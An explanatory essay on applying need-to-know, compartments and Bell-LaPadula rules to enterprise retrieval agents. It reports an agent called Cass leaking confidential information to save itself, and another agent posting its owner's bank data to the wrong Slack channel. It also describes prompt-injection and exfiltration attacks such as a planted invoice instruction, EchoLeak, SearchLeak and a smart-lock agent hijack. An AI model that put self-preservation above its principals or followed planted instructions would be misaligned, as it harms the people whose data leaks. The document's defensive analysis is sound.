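# Need-to-know and compartments for AI agents that search company data

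## How secrets are classified and how retrieval agents work

Governments use need-to-know and compartments to limit who learns a secret. To apply need-to-know, an official asks whether a person requires specific information for an authorised task. A compartment is a named set of information open only to people its managers have admitted, no matter how trusted others are. Both practices developed around human readers, but companies now have a comparable problem with software. Many run retrieval agents, which are AI systems that search an organisation's documents, mail and databases over several steps, then write an answer or act on what they find. Such an agent can go through more files in a minute than an employee reads in a month, and it shows what it finds to whoever asked. Whether the government practices can control this depends on how the practices and the agents work in detail.

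### Classified information in the United States

American presidents have set most of the rules for government secrets by executive order since 1940, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. Barack Obama set the current rules in *Executive Order 13526* (2009), and *Classified National Security Information* (2010), in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the procedures for applying them.

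Both the order and the rule are still in force. The text of the rule as of 16 July 2026 cites the order as its legal authority. In May 2026 the Public Interest Declassification Board, a statutory advisory body, was still studying structural reform and mentioned no replacement order in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026). In September 2026 Lauren Harper complained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* that classification is governed almost entirely by executive orders. The main exception is information about nuclear weapons, which falls under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954.

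The order has three levels, or ranks of sensitivity, based on the damage to national security that an official could reasonably expect from unauthorised disclosure. The last column below gives the number of officials who held delegated power to classify at each level, as reported in the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

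| Level | Expected damage from disclosure | Officials with delegated authority, fiscal year 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Damage | 4 |
| Secret | Serious damage | 963 |
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage | 694 |

No scale defines words like "serious" and "grave", but the official who classifies information must be able to identify or describe the damage, which makes the words somewhat less vague. The information must also belong to the government or be under its control, and it must fall into one of eight subject categories, such as military plans or intelligence sources. An official with significant doubt about whether to classify should leave the information unclassified, and one with doubt about the level should choose the lower. Harper complains that officials tend to do the opposite, and that agencies disagree about the same document. For example, the State Department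 may approve a document for release and the CIA may then overrule it.

Few people may make the first decision that something is secret. They are the President, the Vice President, agency heads, officials designated by the President, and officials with a written delegation. The Information Security Oversight Office counted 1,661 such delegations across 19 agencies. These officials must take yearly training, which covers how to avoid over-classification, and those who miss it lose the authority until they take it.

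Everyone else works from decisions already made. A person who summarises a Secret memo needs no authority to classify, but must carry the memo's markings into the summary. Marking a new text according to the labels of its sources is called derivative classification, and it accounts for nearly all classification decisions. In 2017, the last year with published totals, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, a ratio of more than 800 to one. (The oversight office then stopped publishing the totals because the agencies' data were so poor, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute.) A retrieval agent that summarises a firm's papers does much the same job as a derivative classifier, usually without any instructions on how to mark the result. The instructions given to officials can also be flawed. In fiscal year 2024 the oversight office examined nine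 classification guides, which tell staff which facts are secret and at what level, and found fault with all but one.

Reading a secret takes more than rank. Under Obama's order, a person may have access to classified information only on three conditions:

- an agency head or that person's designee has found the reader eligible, which in ordinary speech is a clearance, an official finding that someone may be trusted with information up to a given level;
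- the reader has signed an approved non-disclosure agreement;
- the reader has a need-to-know, meaning that someone in the executive branch has determined that the reader requires specific classified information to perform or assist in a lawful and authorised government function.

A person must meet all of these conditions, so a Top Secret clearance alone does not entitle its holder to see a Secret memo about someone else's operation. "Access" here means the ability or opportunity to gain knowledge of the information, so a clerk with the key to a cabinet has access to its contents even without opening a drawer. These rules concern people, and the order's drafters did not have to decide whose clearance should govern an answer written by a program.

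Compartments restrict access further, so a clearance alone is not enough to see the information in them. The order regulates one strict form, the special access program. A handful of senior officials may create one when a statute requires it, or when the threat to specific information is exceptional and the normal rules for its level seem too weak. Writers mark each portion of a document, usually a paragraph, with a label that gives its level and any compartments. The document as a whole takes the highest level found in any portion. Declassification is the authorised change of information from classified to unclassified, while the order calls a move to a lower level downgrading. The original classifier sets a date or event for declassification at the start, in most cases no more than 25 years away.

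### A secret purchase in Lyon

Consider an invented firm of 3,000 people that is secretly buying a competitor in Lyon. The papers on the deal sit in a folder that only a small team can open. But the deal also leaves traces in ordinary business records, and every finance analyst may read four of them:

- room bookings for outside deal lawyers;
- executives' travel to Lyon;
- a purchase order for a virtual data room, an online store in which the parties to a sale exchange confidential documents;
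- a hiring freeze in one division.

Finance pays for the rooms, flights and software, and it can hardly budget for salaries without knowing where hiring has stopped, so this is not careless.

The firm uses access lists to control who can read its data. An access list names the people, groups or programs that may open a particular file, folder, mailbox or database, and each entry is a permission. *ARBITER* (2025) describes how companies have traditionally managed permissions by role. An administrator gives each employee a predefined role, which determines the documents that employee can open. "Finance analyst" is one such role, and it carries permission for all four fragments.

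One of the analysts is preparing next quarter's budget. She asks the firm's retrieval agent why hiring has stopped in that division.

### One question, step by step

A program indexes the firm's data long before a user types a query. It copies text out of the firm's systems and cuts it into short passages called chunks. It sends each chunk through an embedding model, a neural network that turns text into a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The model is trained to give passages with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The program stores the vectors in an index along with the text and, if its builders were careful, a copy of each document's permissions.

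When the question arrives, the same model embeds it, and the search ranks chunks by how close their vectors lie to the question's. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector **q** and a chunk's vector **d**:

similarity(**q**, **d**) = (**q** · **d**) / (|**q**| |**d**|)

A value near 1 means a close match in meaning. Many systems add keyword matching so that an exact name also counts. The software puts the few best-ranked chunks into the context, which is all the text the language model receives before it writes its answer: its standing instructions, the question, the conversation so far and these chunks.

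This arrangement is called retrieval-augmented generation. *AGL-1* (2026) calls the basic version a relevance engine and judges it insufficient for company use because nothing in it depends on who is asking or why. Retrieval also creates a new way for data to leak. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system can reveal private details from a document that was never in the model's training data.

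An agent goes further than one search. Suppose the first search returns the notice of the hiring freeze, which gives no reason. The model can then write a tool call, a structured request that the surrounding software carries out, such as a database query or a calendar lookup. The software adds the result to the context and runs the model again. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the whole run as a sequence:

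E = i₁, φ₁, r₁, i₂, φ₂, r₂, …, iₙ, ∅, rₙ

Each i is a step in which the model runs, each φ is a tool call, and each r is the response. In the last step, the model makes no call (∅), and rₙ is the final answer.

To answer the analyst's question, the agent might read the notice, then search recent purchases for signs of cost-cutting and find the order for the data room. It looks up what the data room is for and finds the lawyers' bookings in the calendar. It then searches for the executives who approved the freeze and finds their trips to Lyon. The analyst asked nothing about an acquisition, and each lookup stayed within her permissions, but the agent's context now holds all four fragments together. A person would have had to think of searching four separate systems to gather them.

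Arceo and Narsing warn that tools often run with the agent's credentials instead of the asker's, and so may fetch files that she could not open herself. During a long conversation, the agent can also keep old results in its context without rechecking whether the reader may still see them.

Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material an agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. This works because the model receives its instructions and the retrieved documents as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. A supplier to the invented firm could hide a line in an invoice telling any AI system that reads it to look up the executives' travel and include the itinerary in its reply. If the agent later drafts an email to that supplier, the supplier learns about Lyon without breaking into any system.

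### Where a rule can act

A rule about secrets can apply at four points in this process: indexing, retrieval, writing and release. Liu and colleagues divide the process slightly more finely. Their survey of 118 papers includes only defences that act on the query, the document collection, the index, the context or the output.

During **indexing**, the firm decides which documents the agent can ever find. It can leave the deal papers out altogether or put them in a separate index, a method called namespace separation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates this method as strong protection for the most sensitive classes of data, but notes that it duplicates documents and that the number of indexes multiplies as categories combine. Storing permissions with each chunk takes fewer resources, but a policy change then requires updating every chunk. The index itself also needs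 protection, because an attacker who obtains the stored vectors can use a trained decoder to recover the original text.

At **retrieval**, the software checks permissions while it searches. Arceo and Narsing define the set of documents that a secure search may return as

{ d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit }

where D is the whole collection, q the question, θ a threshold of relevance and P(u, d) the access decision for user u and document d. Ordinary search applies only the first half. To see how much the second half matters, they built a test system with 300 synthetic documents, divided equally among a finance, an engineering and a legal group, and sent it 300 queries in which a member of one group asked about another's material. Without the permission check, 98 to 100% of the queries brought back at least one forbidden passage. With it, none did. The check added about 19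 milliseconds to a process in which the model itself takes seconds.

The result is convincing for the narrow thing it measures, but it also matters a good deal whether a system filters before or after it searches. Some systems search everything first and then drop the forbidden passages. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats this as the weakest method, because a single faulty filter can let a forbidden passage reach the model. In the tests by Arceo and Narsing, the late filter leaked nothing, but the search became far less useful as the index grew. Recall among the top five results, the share of relevant documents that the search finds, fell from 1.000 with 100 chunks in the index to 0.002 with 50,000, because other groups' documents had filled the top places before the filter removed them. A firm of 3,000 people would have far more than 50,000 chunks.

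They also tried 90 prompt injections, and the permission check again stopped every leak. In their threat model, the injections come from a malicious user's own queries, and the check works because rewording a query doesn't change what that user may open. It would do much less against the supplier's invoice, because the analyst is allowed to read both the invoice and the records that its instruction tells the agent to retrieve.

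At the **writing** stage, a rule governs what the model does with the passages in its context. The firm might redact names beforehand or instruct the model to avoid certain subjects. This is weak protection. Arceo and Narsing assume that the model may leak anything it receives, so their system does all its checking before the context is assembled. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) argues that checking identity before retrieval is no longer enough either, since models can infer sensitive information from fragments that look harmless. The review favours a second permissions check, down to individual names and entities, just before the passages reach the model. That would help with a stray salary figure, but it is less clear what it would remove in the Lyon case, where the analyst is allowed to see each fragment.

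**Release** is the last point, when the answer goes to its audience, which is everyone who will be able to read it. The audience may include people other than the asker, for instance when she asks in a shared channel. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that every piece of content in an output must be authorised for all its intended recipients. A firm can also scan the answer for protected material before release, but scanning for copied wording gives little protection. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, a guard against copied eight-word sequences cut verbatim copying of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 0.0%, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the last answer, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts.

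Papers differ on whether a language model should check access. *ARBITER* uses one to read the request and the documents and judge whether the user's role allows the access. This saves a firm from training a separate document classifier, but the system reached only 85% accuracy on synthetic roles. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* requires enforcement to be deterministic and provable. Deterministic enforcement looks right for deciding who may open which file, since an ordinary program can look up the answer. But access lists don't record whether a person needs the file for today's task, so some judgement is hard to avoid there.

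### Labels and access lists

The main difference is that governments label information and vet people before giving them access, while most companies have only access lists.

A classification label records an official's decisions about what level of protection a document needs, given what disclosure would do, and when that protection should end. An access list records only who may open a file, without explaining why it is closed to others, how much harm a leak would cause or whether the people listed need it for their present work. *AGL-1* would have companies restrict retrieval by data classification, time-limited entitlement and business purpose as well as by role, and much of that would rebuild what the government's system starts with. Companies do have a rough counterpart to the non-disclosure agreement in the confidentiality clauses of their employment contracts. But few put a finance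 analyst through anything like a clearance investigation, and fewer still ask her to show a need for each record.

Classification markings and access lists also work differently when someone writes a new text from old ones. A derivative classifier must carry the sources' markings into the summary, so the protection moves with the information. An access list covers only the original file. When the agent writes the analyst a paragraph drawn from a calendar, a travel system, a purchasing database and a staff notice, that paragraph has no access list, and she can paste it into an email to anyone.

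In the Lyon case, no one has labeled a room booking, and doing so would seem odd. An American official who saw the same pattern in unclassified records could classify the compilation if it revealed a damaging connection that the individual items did not. The firm has not given anyone that job, and its software has correctly approved each of the analyst's lookups.

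## Whose clearance governs an agent's answer

In the Lyon case, the firm's software checked every lookup against the analyst's own permissions. The firm could instead have given the agent its own account, or let it open only what both it and the analyst may open. Government offices seldom face this choice, because the person who reads a secret file is usually the person who holds the clearance. When an analyst asks an agent a question, the software reads the files, and a channel of colleagues may see the answer.

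### What a clearance certifies

A clearance rests on an investigation into someone's past. *Lecture 4* of a university course on computer security (Hook, 2008) says that Top Secret requires an in-depth background check, Secret requires a routine one, and material that is merely sensitive requires none. Investigators look at factors such as debts, foreign ties and criminal records because these may show how a person would behave under pressure. The government assumes that the person's character will stay roughly the same until the next investigation. It also relies on the threat of punishment, since an official who leaks can lose the clearance and the job, and sometimes go to prison.

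Testing an agent is a fair counterpart to running a background check on a person. A firm can test an agent on thousands of planted documents before giving it real ones, which no investigator can do with a job applicant.

Loyalty is harder to match in an agent. Training gives a language model fairly stable habits, such as refusing certain requests, but a hidden instruction like the one in the supplier's invoice can change what the agent does halfway through a task. A bribe or a threat can also turn a person, but seldom that quickly.

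Punishment barely carries over from people to agents. A firm can switch an agent off, but there is little reason to think the threat deters leaks, and it might even encourage them. In an experiment by the mathematician Hannah Fry, an autonomous agent called Cass gave out confidential information to save itself, according to Human Resources Director's *An AI agent gave out confidential information to save itself* (2026). That is a single case, but it suggests that firms shouldn't count on threats. The people who deploy an agent can still face punishment, which gives them a reason to restrict it.

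### No reading up, no writing down

In the early 1970s the American military wanted people with different clearances to share one computer, and it had to decide how far to trust the programs they ran. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, gave a mathematical description of a secure computer that still shapes the field. In the Bell-LaPadula scheme, every file has a label, and so does every running program that acts for a user. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and it includes all of the other's compartments. Metere (2026), in *enclawed*, a design for a more secure AI assistant, writes this as

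a ⪰ b if and only if ℓₐ ≥ ℓ_b and C_b ⊆ Cₐ

where ℓ is the level and C is the set of compartments. Two rules follow:

- no reading up: a program may read a file only if the program's label dominates the file's;
- no writing down: a program may write to a file only if the file's label dominates the program's.

Suppose a program runs at Secret with the compartment Lyon. It may read a Secret Lyon memo or a Confidential staff notice with no compartment, but not a Top Secret memo or a Secret memo in a Payroll compartment. It may add to the Secret Lyon memo but not to the staff notice, because people without access to Lyon can read the notice. Ordinary access lists also apply, so a document's owner can still deny access to someone whose label is high enough.

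The rule against reading up has computers enforce what guards already enforced at the filing cabinet. The rule against writing down is stranger, since cleared officials write to uncleared people every day. It exists because a program might leak information without an honest user's knowledge. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* gives the example of a programmer who writes a word processor for an office and wants to read colleagues' private files. The programmer adds a hidden function, called a Trojan horse, that copies files whenever a colleague uses the word processor. The operating system allows the copying because the files' owner is running the program. In the same way, a person cleared only for Secret could use a Trojan horse to get Top Secret information from a loyal colleague.

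The "no writing down" rule stops a word processor from leaking a Top Secret document to a programmer with a lower clearance, because a program running at Top Secret can't write anywhere that programmer can read. Nobody has to inspect the word processor or decide whether its programmer is honest. *Security theory for data flow and access control* (2025) describes the general aim, which is that data from one place should reach only certain other places, even if it passes through several intermediaries.

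### Vetted person or untrusted program

A retrieval agent looks more like the word processor than like the official. It works for an honest user and has that user's access, but someone else may control part of what it does. It is also easier to subvert, because an attacker only has to get a document into its search results, whereas the programmer had to install hidden code in advance.

Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, call an agent "a subject that writes its own program" because it chooses its tool calls, their order and their contents as it runs. They argue that for sixty years access control has relied on code the user trusts to fix those requests in advance. This difference weakens the case for clearing an agent the way one clears a person. A developer can test a model thoroughly, but the agent's behavior also depends on what it reads while running.

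A serious objection to a strict ban on writing down is that an agent, unlike a Trojan horse, has some judgement, and firms use agents because of it. An official who has read a Secret report may still send an unclassified email to book a meeting room, and the government trusts her to leave the secret out. Under the ban, an agent that had opened one Lyon paper couldn't order lunch for the deal team. Later versions of the Bell-LaPadula scheme exempted some "trusted subjects" from the rule for this reason. A firm might likewise exempt agents that have passed enough tests.

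The objection is right about the drawbacks, but measured results don't yet support the exemption. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, ran an unprotected agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in simulated banking, travel, chat and office tools. The attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time overall and 84.13% in the chat tasks. Agents also make privacy mistakes without such instructions. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, cites CI-Work, a benchmark of simulated office work that found privacy violation rates of 15.8% to 50.9%. Stronger models will presumably do better, but an official whom strangers could talk into misusing her access about 40% of the time would soon lose her clearance. The older trusted subjects were also ordinary programs that reviewers could examine line by line, which nobody can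 do with a language model.

A compromise is to keep the ban but let harmless messages through. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses three ranks, with public destinations at the bottom, the agent's context in the middle and protected records at the top. Once the agent has read a protected record, the software keeps anything derived from that record from reaching a public destination, unless a separate model judges the message unrelated to the protected records, as it would the lunch order. But the guarantee then holds only as long as the checking model makes no mistakes.

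### Borrowed, separate and intersecting permissions

In the simplest design, the agent borrows the user's permissions, so the software blocks it from opening anything the user couldn't. Employees often set this up themselves. Microsoft 365, for example, by default lets a user give an outside app access to her mailbox by clicking Allow (Heaton 2026, *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*). The agent also inherits any overly broad permissions the user has never noticed.

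Borrowing exposes the agent to the confused-deputy problem, in which someone with little authority tricks a program with more into using it on their behalf. Ji and colleagues give an example from Android phones, where an app without permission to know the phone's location could get it through the settings app, which had permission. The settings app is the deputy. It stays within its own permissions but uses them on behalf of an app that lacks them.

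Security researchers have found this problem twice in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a firm's mail and files. Aim Security disclosed one such flaw, EchoLeak, in June 2025. According to *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026), an attacker only had to send the victim an email with hidden instructions. The victim didn't need to open it. Copilot retrieved the email along with the victim's own files, followed the instructions and put private data into a web address that carried it out of the firm.

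Varonis, another security company, disclosed SearchLeak in June 2026. This time the victim had to click a link, but the link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, so filters were unlikely to catch it. One click could have given the attacker emails, calendar entries and indexed files, as The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports. The attacker needed neither a stolen account nor special privileges, according to *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026). Microsoft has fixed both flaws. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) gives two severity scores for SearchLeak, 6.5 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the American vulnerability database.

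In both cases, Copilot opened only what the victim was entitled to open, so even a perfect permission check at retrieval would have made no difference. Kolhe argues that such systems check who is fetching the data but not who will receive it. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells access-control software, but the argument fits both flaws. Checking the destination can also fail. In a similar flaw in Salesforce's agent, one web domain on the approved list had expired, and anyone could buy it for $5.

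The second design gives the agent its own account. The firm can then see in its logs what the agent did, and can cut off the agent without touching anyone else's access. This suits a program that reconciles ledgers every night without taking questions. However, an agent that answers everyone's questions needs an account with enough access to serve them all, and each person who can ask it gains some of that access. If the account can open the Lyon folder and the analyst asks why hiring has stopped, the agent may tell her about the purchase, a confused-deputy problem in which she is unintentionally the low-authority party.

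Silverlock adds that such accounts tend to have broad powers and keys that remain valid long after a ten-minute task is over. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 count of 7,973 reachable servers that offer tools to agents, of which 40.55% required no authentication at all.

The problem gets worse when agents can call on each other. Ji and colleagues built a case in which a user installs a web-search agent from an outside developer. The search agent can't control the house's locks, but it has hidden instructions to ask the smart-lock agent to open the front door, and the smart-lock agent complies. Limits on individual agents don't help much here because, as Wei and Xiong observe, two agents that are each allowed one purchase will make two purchases.

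A third design allows only what both the user and the agent may do. Silverlock would narrow this further by adding the task:

allowed = P(user) ∩ P(agent) ∩ P(task)

P(task) comes from a template that a person approved in advance, such as "read these three tables and post to this channel". In the Lyon case, the analyst's agent might have a template for budget work that covers purchase orders and staff notices but not calendars or travel. It could find the hiring freeze and the data room, but not the lawyers or the flights. It couldn't open the deal folder because the analyst can't, whatever the agent's account allows.

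This is the safest of the designs, because each of the others would also allow anything it allows. It still fails in two ways. First, an agent that answers email has to read email, so if its template also lets it load web addresses, an attack like EchoLeak could work using only permissions in the intersection. Second, someone has to write the templates. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that an agent often has no developer who sets a policy for each task, only a user who types a request and may know nothing about security. A template for ledgers is easy enough to write, but it is much less obvious what a template for "answer my questions" should include.

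Silverlock proposes a rule similar to "no writing down" for attacks inside the intersection. Before an agent receives protected data, the system closes the routes by which that data could leave. In one worked example, a finance agent may open support cases with a payment processor, but it loses that permission just before it reads the processor's report. The agent then encounters a planted instruction to attach the account history to a support case, and the attempt fails. Silverlock describes an architecture but gives no measurements, so it is unclear how much ordinary work the closures would interrupt.

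### Everyone who will read the answer

These designs determine what an agent may fetch for the person who asks, but they don't account for other people who can read the answer. Kolhe retells an example from the OpenID Foundation in which a chief financial officer (CFO) gives an agent her own access and adds it to a Slack channel. When a junior analyst asks about the quarter's compensation budget, the agent confirms that the CFO may open the salary schedules. It then answers in the channel, revealing the chief executive's pay to everyone there.

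The principle that an answer's content must be authorised for all its recipients would prevent this. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft, who argue for it in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, turn it into a test that the software applies before any document enters the context:

usable documents = { d : every person in the audience may open d }

If Alice asks for a draft reply to Bob, the agent may use only documents that both of them can read. If the reply also goes to Charlie, he must be able to read them too. If any of them can't read a document, the system must get Alice's consent to use it or leave it out.

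The argument for using the recipient's clearance is that wording can't separate an honest request from a malicious one. Alice's manager might email to ask for a project's revenue, and an attacker might hide the same question in a message. The requests differ in who receives the answer, which a program can check reliably. Bhatt and colleagues also found that a sender reviewing a draft can miss a leak and approve it, because a confidential figure can be hidden in a detail that looks innocent.

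They describe the protection as provable, which is fair as long as the access lists are right and the secret is in a document that someone can't open. The Lyon fragments would pass the test in a channel of finance analysts.

Limiting an agent to files that everyone in a channel can open makes it less useful. Suppose Nadia can read 1,000 files, Tom 600 and Priya 300, but only 120 are open to all three. An agent answering in their shared channel can use only those 120, which are 12% of Nadia's files, 20% of Tom's and 40% of Priya's. If it used Nadia's permissions instead, it could also draw on 880 files that at least one of her colleagues isn't allowed to read.

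To get a rough idea of what is lost, imagine that a question needs three files and that these are a random draw from Nadia's 1,000. The chance that all three are among the common 120 is

(120/1,000) × (119/999) × (118/998) ≈ 0.0017

or about one in 600. Real questions aren't random, and people who share a channel mostly discuss work they share, so the true figure is probably far higher. But each new member can only shrink the common set or leave it as it is. A guest from outside the firm may reduce it to almost nothing.

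The agent could answer Nadia privately from all 1,000 files and use only the 120 when it posts to the channel. That restores much of her access, but colleagues then get different answers to the same question and lose some of the benefit of asking together. The software must also avoid reusing Nadia's saved answer for Tom, an error Silverlock calls an authorisation bug. Silverlock doubts that anyone can yet build end-to-end access control for shared agents, and knows of no widely used system that has it.

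An agent can also send information to the wrong audience without a shared question or an attacker. In October 2026, Shane Mac, the head of a software company, described how a personal finance agent he had set up did this. According to Heaton, Mac gave the agent read-only access to his bank accounts and told it to report only to a group chat called "My Personal Exec Team". On its first monthly run, it posted the report to a company Slack channel called "Exec-team". *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) says the report covered his balance, his savings and his biggest expenses, including septic tank drains for a home gym in a barn.

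*Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) describes how an agent posted Mac's bank data to his work Slack, which he had connected to a different agent. All his agents ran on one cloud computer and shared the same connections. Mac disconnected everything afterwards. The agent's read-only access limited what it could do to the bank accounts, but not where it could send the numbers. Checking who could see the post would have stopped it, because Mac's colleagues had no permission to see his bank records.

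### When the documents are inside the model

Some firms also fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on their own documents so that it learns their vocabulary and habits. The model may then reveal what it learned to anyone who uses it, sometimes in new words that no filter would recognise. Because the model answers without retrieving documents, the software can't check permissions at retrieval. Bhatt and colleagues therefore apply the check to the whole model, so that people may use it only if they may open every document in its training set.

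Taken naively, this could leave a firm with a model that nobody may use. The way round it is to choose the documents and the users together. Here is a small firm's access list:

| | Handbook | Sales plan | Budget | Payroll | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Ben | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Chloe | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Dev | yes | no | no | no | yes |

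A firm can map access by drawing a line from each user to each document that the user may open. A biclique is a group of users and a group of documents with a line between every user and every document, so any biclique gives a safe combination. All four people with the handbook form a biclique with four lines, as do Ana alone with her four documents, and Chloe and Dev with the handbook and the contracts. The best choice is Ana, Ben and Chloe with the handbook, sales plan and budget, which has the most lines, at nine. The firm trains the model on those three documents and gives it to those three people, while Dev has to use a general model.

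Finding the largest biclique is very slow in a big firm, so Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut. For each distinct access list, their program collects every document that everyone on the list may open, then adds any other users who can open all those documents. After trying every list, it keeps the combination with the most lines. The table has only four distinct lists, and even large firms tend to have few lists compared with their number of documents. Microsoft offers a version of this in its Copilot Tuning product.

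Counting lines gives the payroll no more weight than the handbook, although the researchers suggest that firms could give some documents or users extra weight. A harder problem is that permissions change. If Ben loses access to the budget next month, he should lose access to the model too, because nobody can easily remove the budget from it.

### Rules that users can't change

The owner of a file or other resource decides who goes on its ordinary access list. Under mandatory access control, the system imposes rules that users and their programs can't override. The classic example is the Bell-LaPadula model. Such rules could have helped Mac, who never intended his bank data to reach Slack.

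Metere's *enclawed* applies Bell-LaPadula fairly directly to an AI assistant. Metere rejected role-based permissions as the main control because they don't reflect how sensitive the data is, and chose labels partly because comparing them is simple arithmetic. A firm can define its own sensitivity levels, such as a scale from Public to Restricted. The software passes 356 tests, 95 of them simulated attacks, but these check the code and don't measure how well an agent works under the rules. The design assumes a single user with the organisation's highest level of trust, so it doesn't cover readers with different clearances.

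Ji and colleagues offer better evidence with their system, SEAgent. It labels each tool by what it acts on, what it does, how sensitive it is, and whether its results are private and trustworthy. As the agent works, SEAgent graphs where information has travelled and checks the graph against a set of rules before each tool call. One rule blocks any path from unvetted outside content to a tool that makes a fairly sensitive change. Another stops highly sensitive personal data from reaching the email tool.

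The table compares SEAgent with an unprotected agent. Correctness is the share of tool calls that matched the right answer. SEAgent's memory module carries information from one request to the next.

| Measure | Unprotected agent | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 39.14% | 0% |
| Correctness, two-tool tasks, memory module off | 79.27% | 71.34% |
| Correctness, two-tool tasks, memory module on | 74.39% | 50.00% |
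| Correctness, tasks with three or more tools, memory module on | 66.67% | 77.78% |

The security result is impressive, with no false alarms in tasks that used one or two tools and a rate of 5.13% in longer ones. The effect on ordinary work is harder to interpret. With the memory module, average performance fell from 72.97% to 68.29%, a loss Ji and colleagues call modest. But performance on two-tool tasks fell from 74% to 50%, which would annoy anyone who relied on them. Performance improved on longer tasks, which suggests that the results vary widely because the groups are small. Ji and colleagues had no large benchmark for the confused-deputy problem, so they showed only that SEAgent blocks the smart-lock attack.

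SEAgent is also looser than Bell-LaPadula. It allows any action that no rule forbids, and when it prompts the user about a risky action, the user can permanently allow that pattern. Its protection therefore depends on someone having foreseen the leak. The rule about personal data covers only the email tool, so it wouldn't have applied to Mac's agent, which posted to Slack. An administrator could add a rule listing the Slack channels that may receive bank data, but would then have to update it whenever someone joined one.

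## Need-to-know as a judgement about the task

Under Bell-LaPadula, an agent cleared for the Lyon compartment could read every Lyon paper at its level, whether it was valuing the competitor or ordering lunch for the deal team. Under need-to-know, access would differ between those two jobs because it depends on the reader's current task, which neither a label nor an access list records.

### One reader, one task, specific information

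Obama's order defines need-to-know as an official determination that "a prospective recipient requires access to specific classified information" for authorised work. Someone must make that determination, so a reader's feeling that a file would help isn't enough. The word "prospective" means the decision comes before the recipient reads the information, and "specific" means that a need for one cable doesn't extend to the whole archive.

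The order also requires agencies to make classified information accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to people who meet all the conditions for access. When lives are in imminent danger, an agency head may even disclose it to people who don't meet those conditions. The drafters evidently thought that withholding a secret could also do harm.

Software usually relies on something easier to compute than need, such as a permission or a score for a passage's relevance to the question. Security engineers add the principle of least privilege, under which a person or program should have only the permissions its work requires. Least privilege sets a goal for the size of the access list, but someone still has to determine what the work requires.

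Suppose a finance analyst has permission to open 40,000 files, uses 200 of them in a year and needs 12 for today's task. She asks an agent for help, and its search returns 30 files, including nine of the 12 she needs.

| Idea | What it asks | Files in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | May she open this file? | 40,000 |
| Least privilege, applied to her job | Does her job require permission for it? | about 200 |
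| Relevance | Does it resemble her question? | 30, including 9 she needs |
| Need-to-know | Does she require it for today's task? | 12 |

She needs 0.03% of the files she is allowed to open. If the firm limited her access to the files she used last year, it would remove 99.5% of her permissions but still leave 188 files that she doesn't need today. It might also remove one that she will need for the first time next month. The search returns 30 files, of which 21 are unnecessary, and misses three that she needs. Relevance also doesn't depend on who is asking. A search for "layoffs" will rank a secret list of layoffs near the top for anyone who has permission to open it.

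### When searching took effort

Microsoft tells administrators that Microsoft 365 Copilot shows users only company data they already have permission to view. Permission therefore serves as a proxy for need. That was tolerable for a long time because exploiting an overly broad permission was tedious. If the analyst spent two minutes on each of her 40,000 files, reading them would take 1,333 hours, or about 33 working weeks. She would also have to suspect something first, and if she asked a colleague where to find the executives' travel records, the colleague might ask why she wanted them.

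An agent removes most of that effort. It searches the index in seconds and can find secrets the user wasn't looking for. In a comic video from December 2026, an employee, Brenda, asks Copilot to help write her goals for the next quarter. Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around losing her job in February. The Fortune article *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) reports that security researchers see real cases of this kind. Michael Bargury, the technology chief of Zenity, said that companies had relied on friction to deter overly curious people, and that "agents don't get frustrated or tired". Bargury spoke of "many cases" but gave no count, and Zenity sells software that monitors agents.

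Still, the mechanism is hard to dispute. Microsoft's deployment guide calls oversharing, or giving more people access than intended, one of the most common risks when organisations introduce Copilot.

### How much companies overshare

In a 2026 survey for Syskit, which sells tools for governing Microsoft 365, Censuswide polled 327 people responsible for IT and security at American and British organisations with at least 500 employees. Poireault (2026), in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*, reports that 76% had deployed or piloted an AI tool on their Microsoft 365 data, but only 43% had completed a thorough review of permissions first. A third had files shared with "Everyone", and 41% had SharePoint sites (shared company document stores) open to all staff. Only 22% had a formal policy on what agents may access.

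In Syskit's *State of M365 governance report 2026* (2026), 91% of respondents believed that AI would show users only content they were authorised to see, while 58% said that confidential content was open to departments that shouldn't see it. Both can be true if "authorised" means only that an access list allows it.

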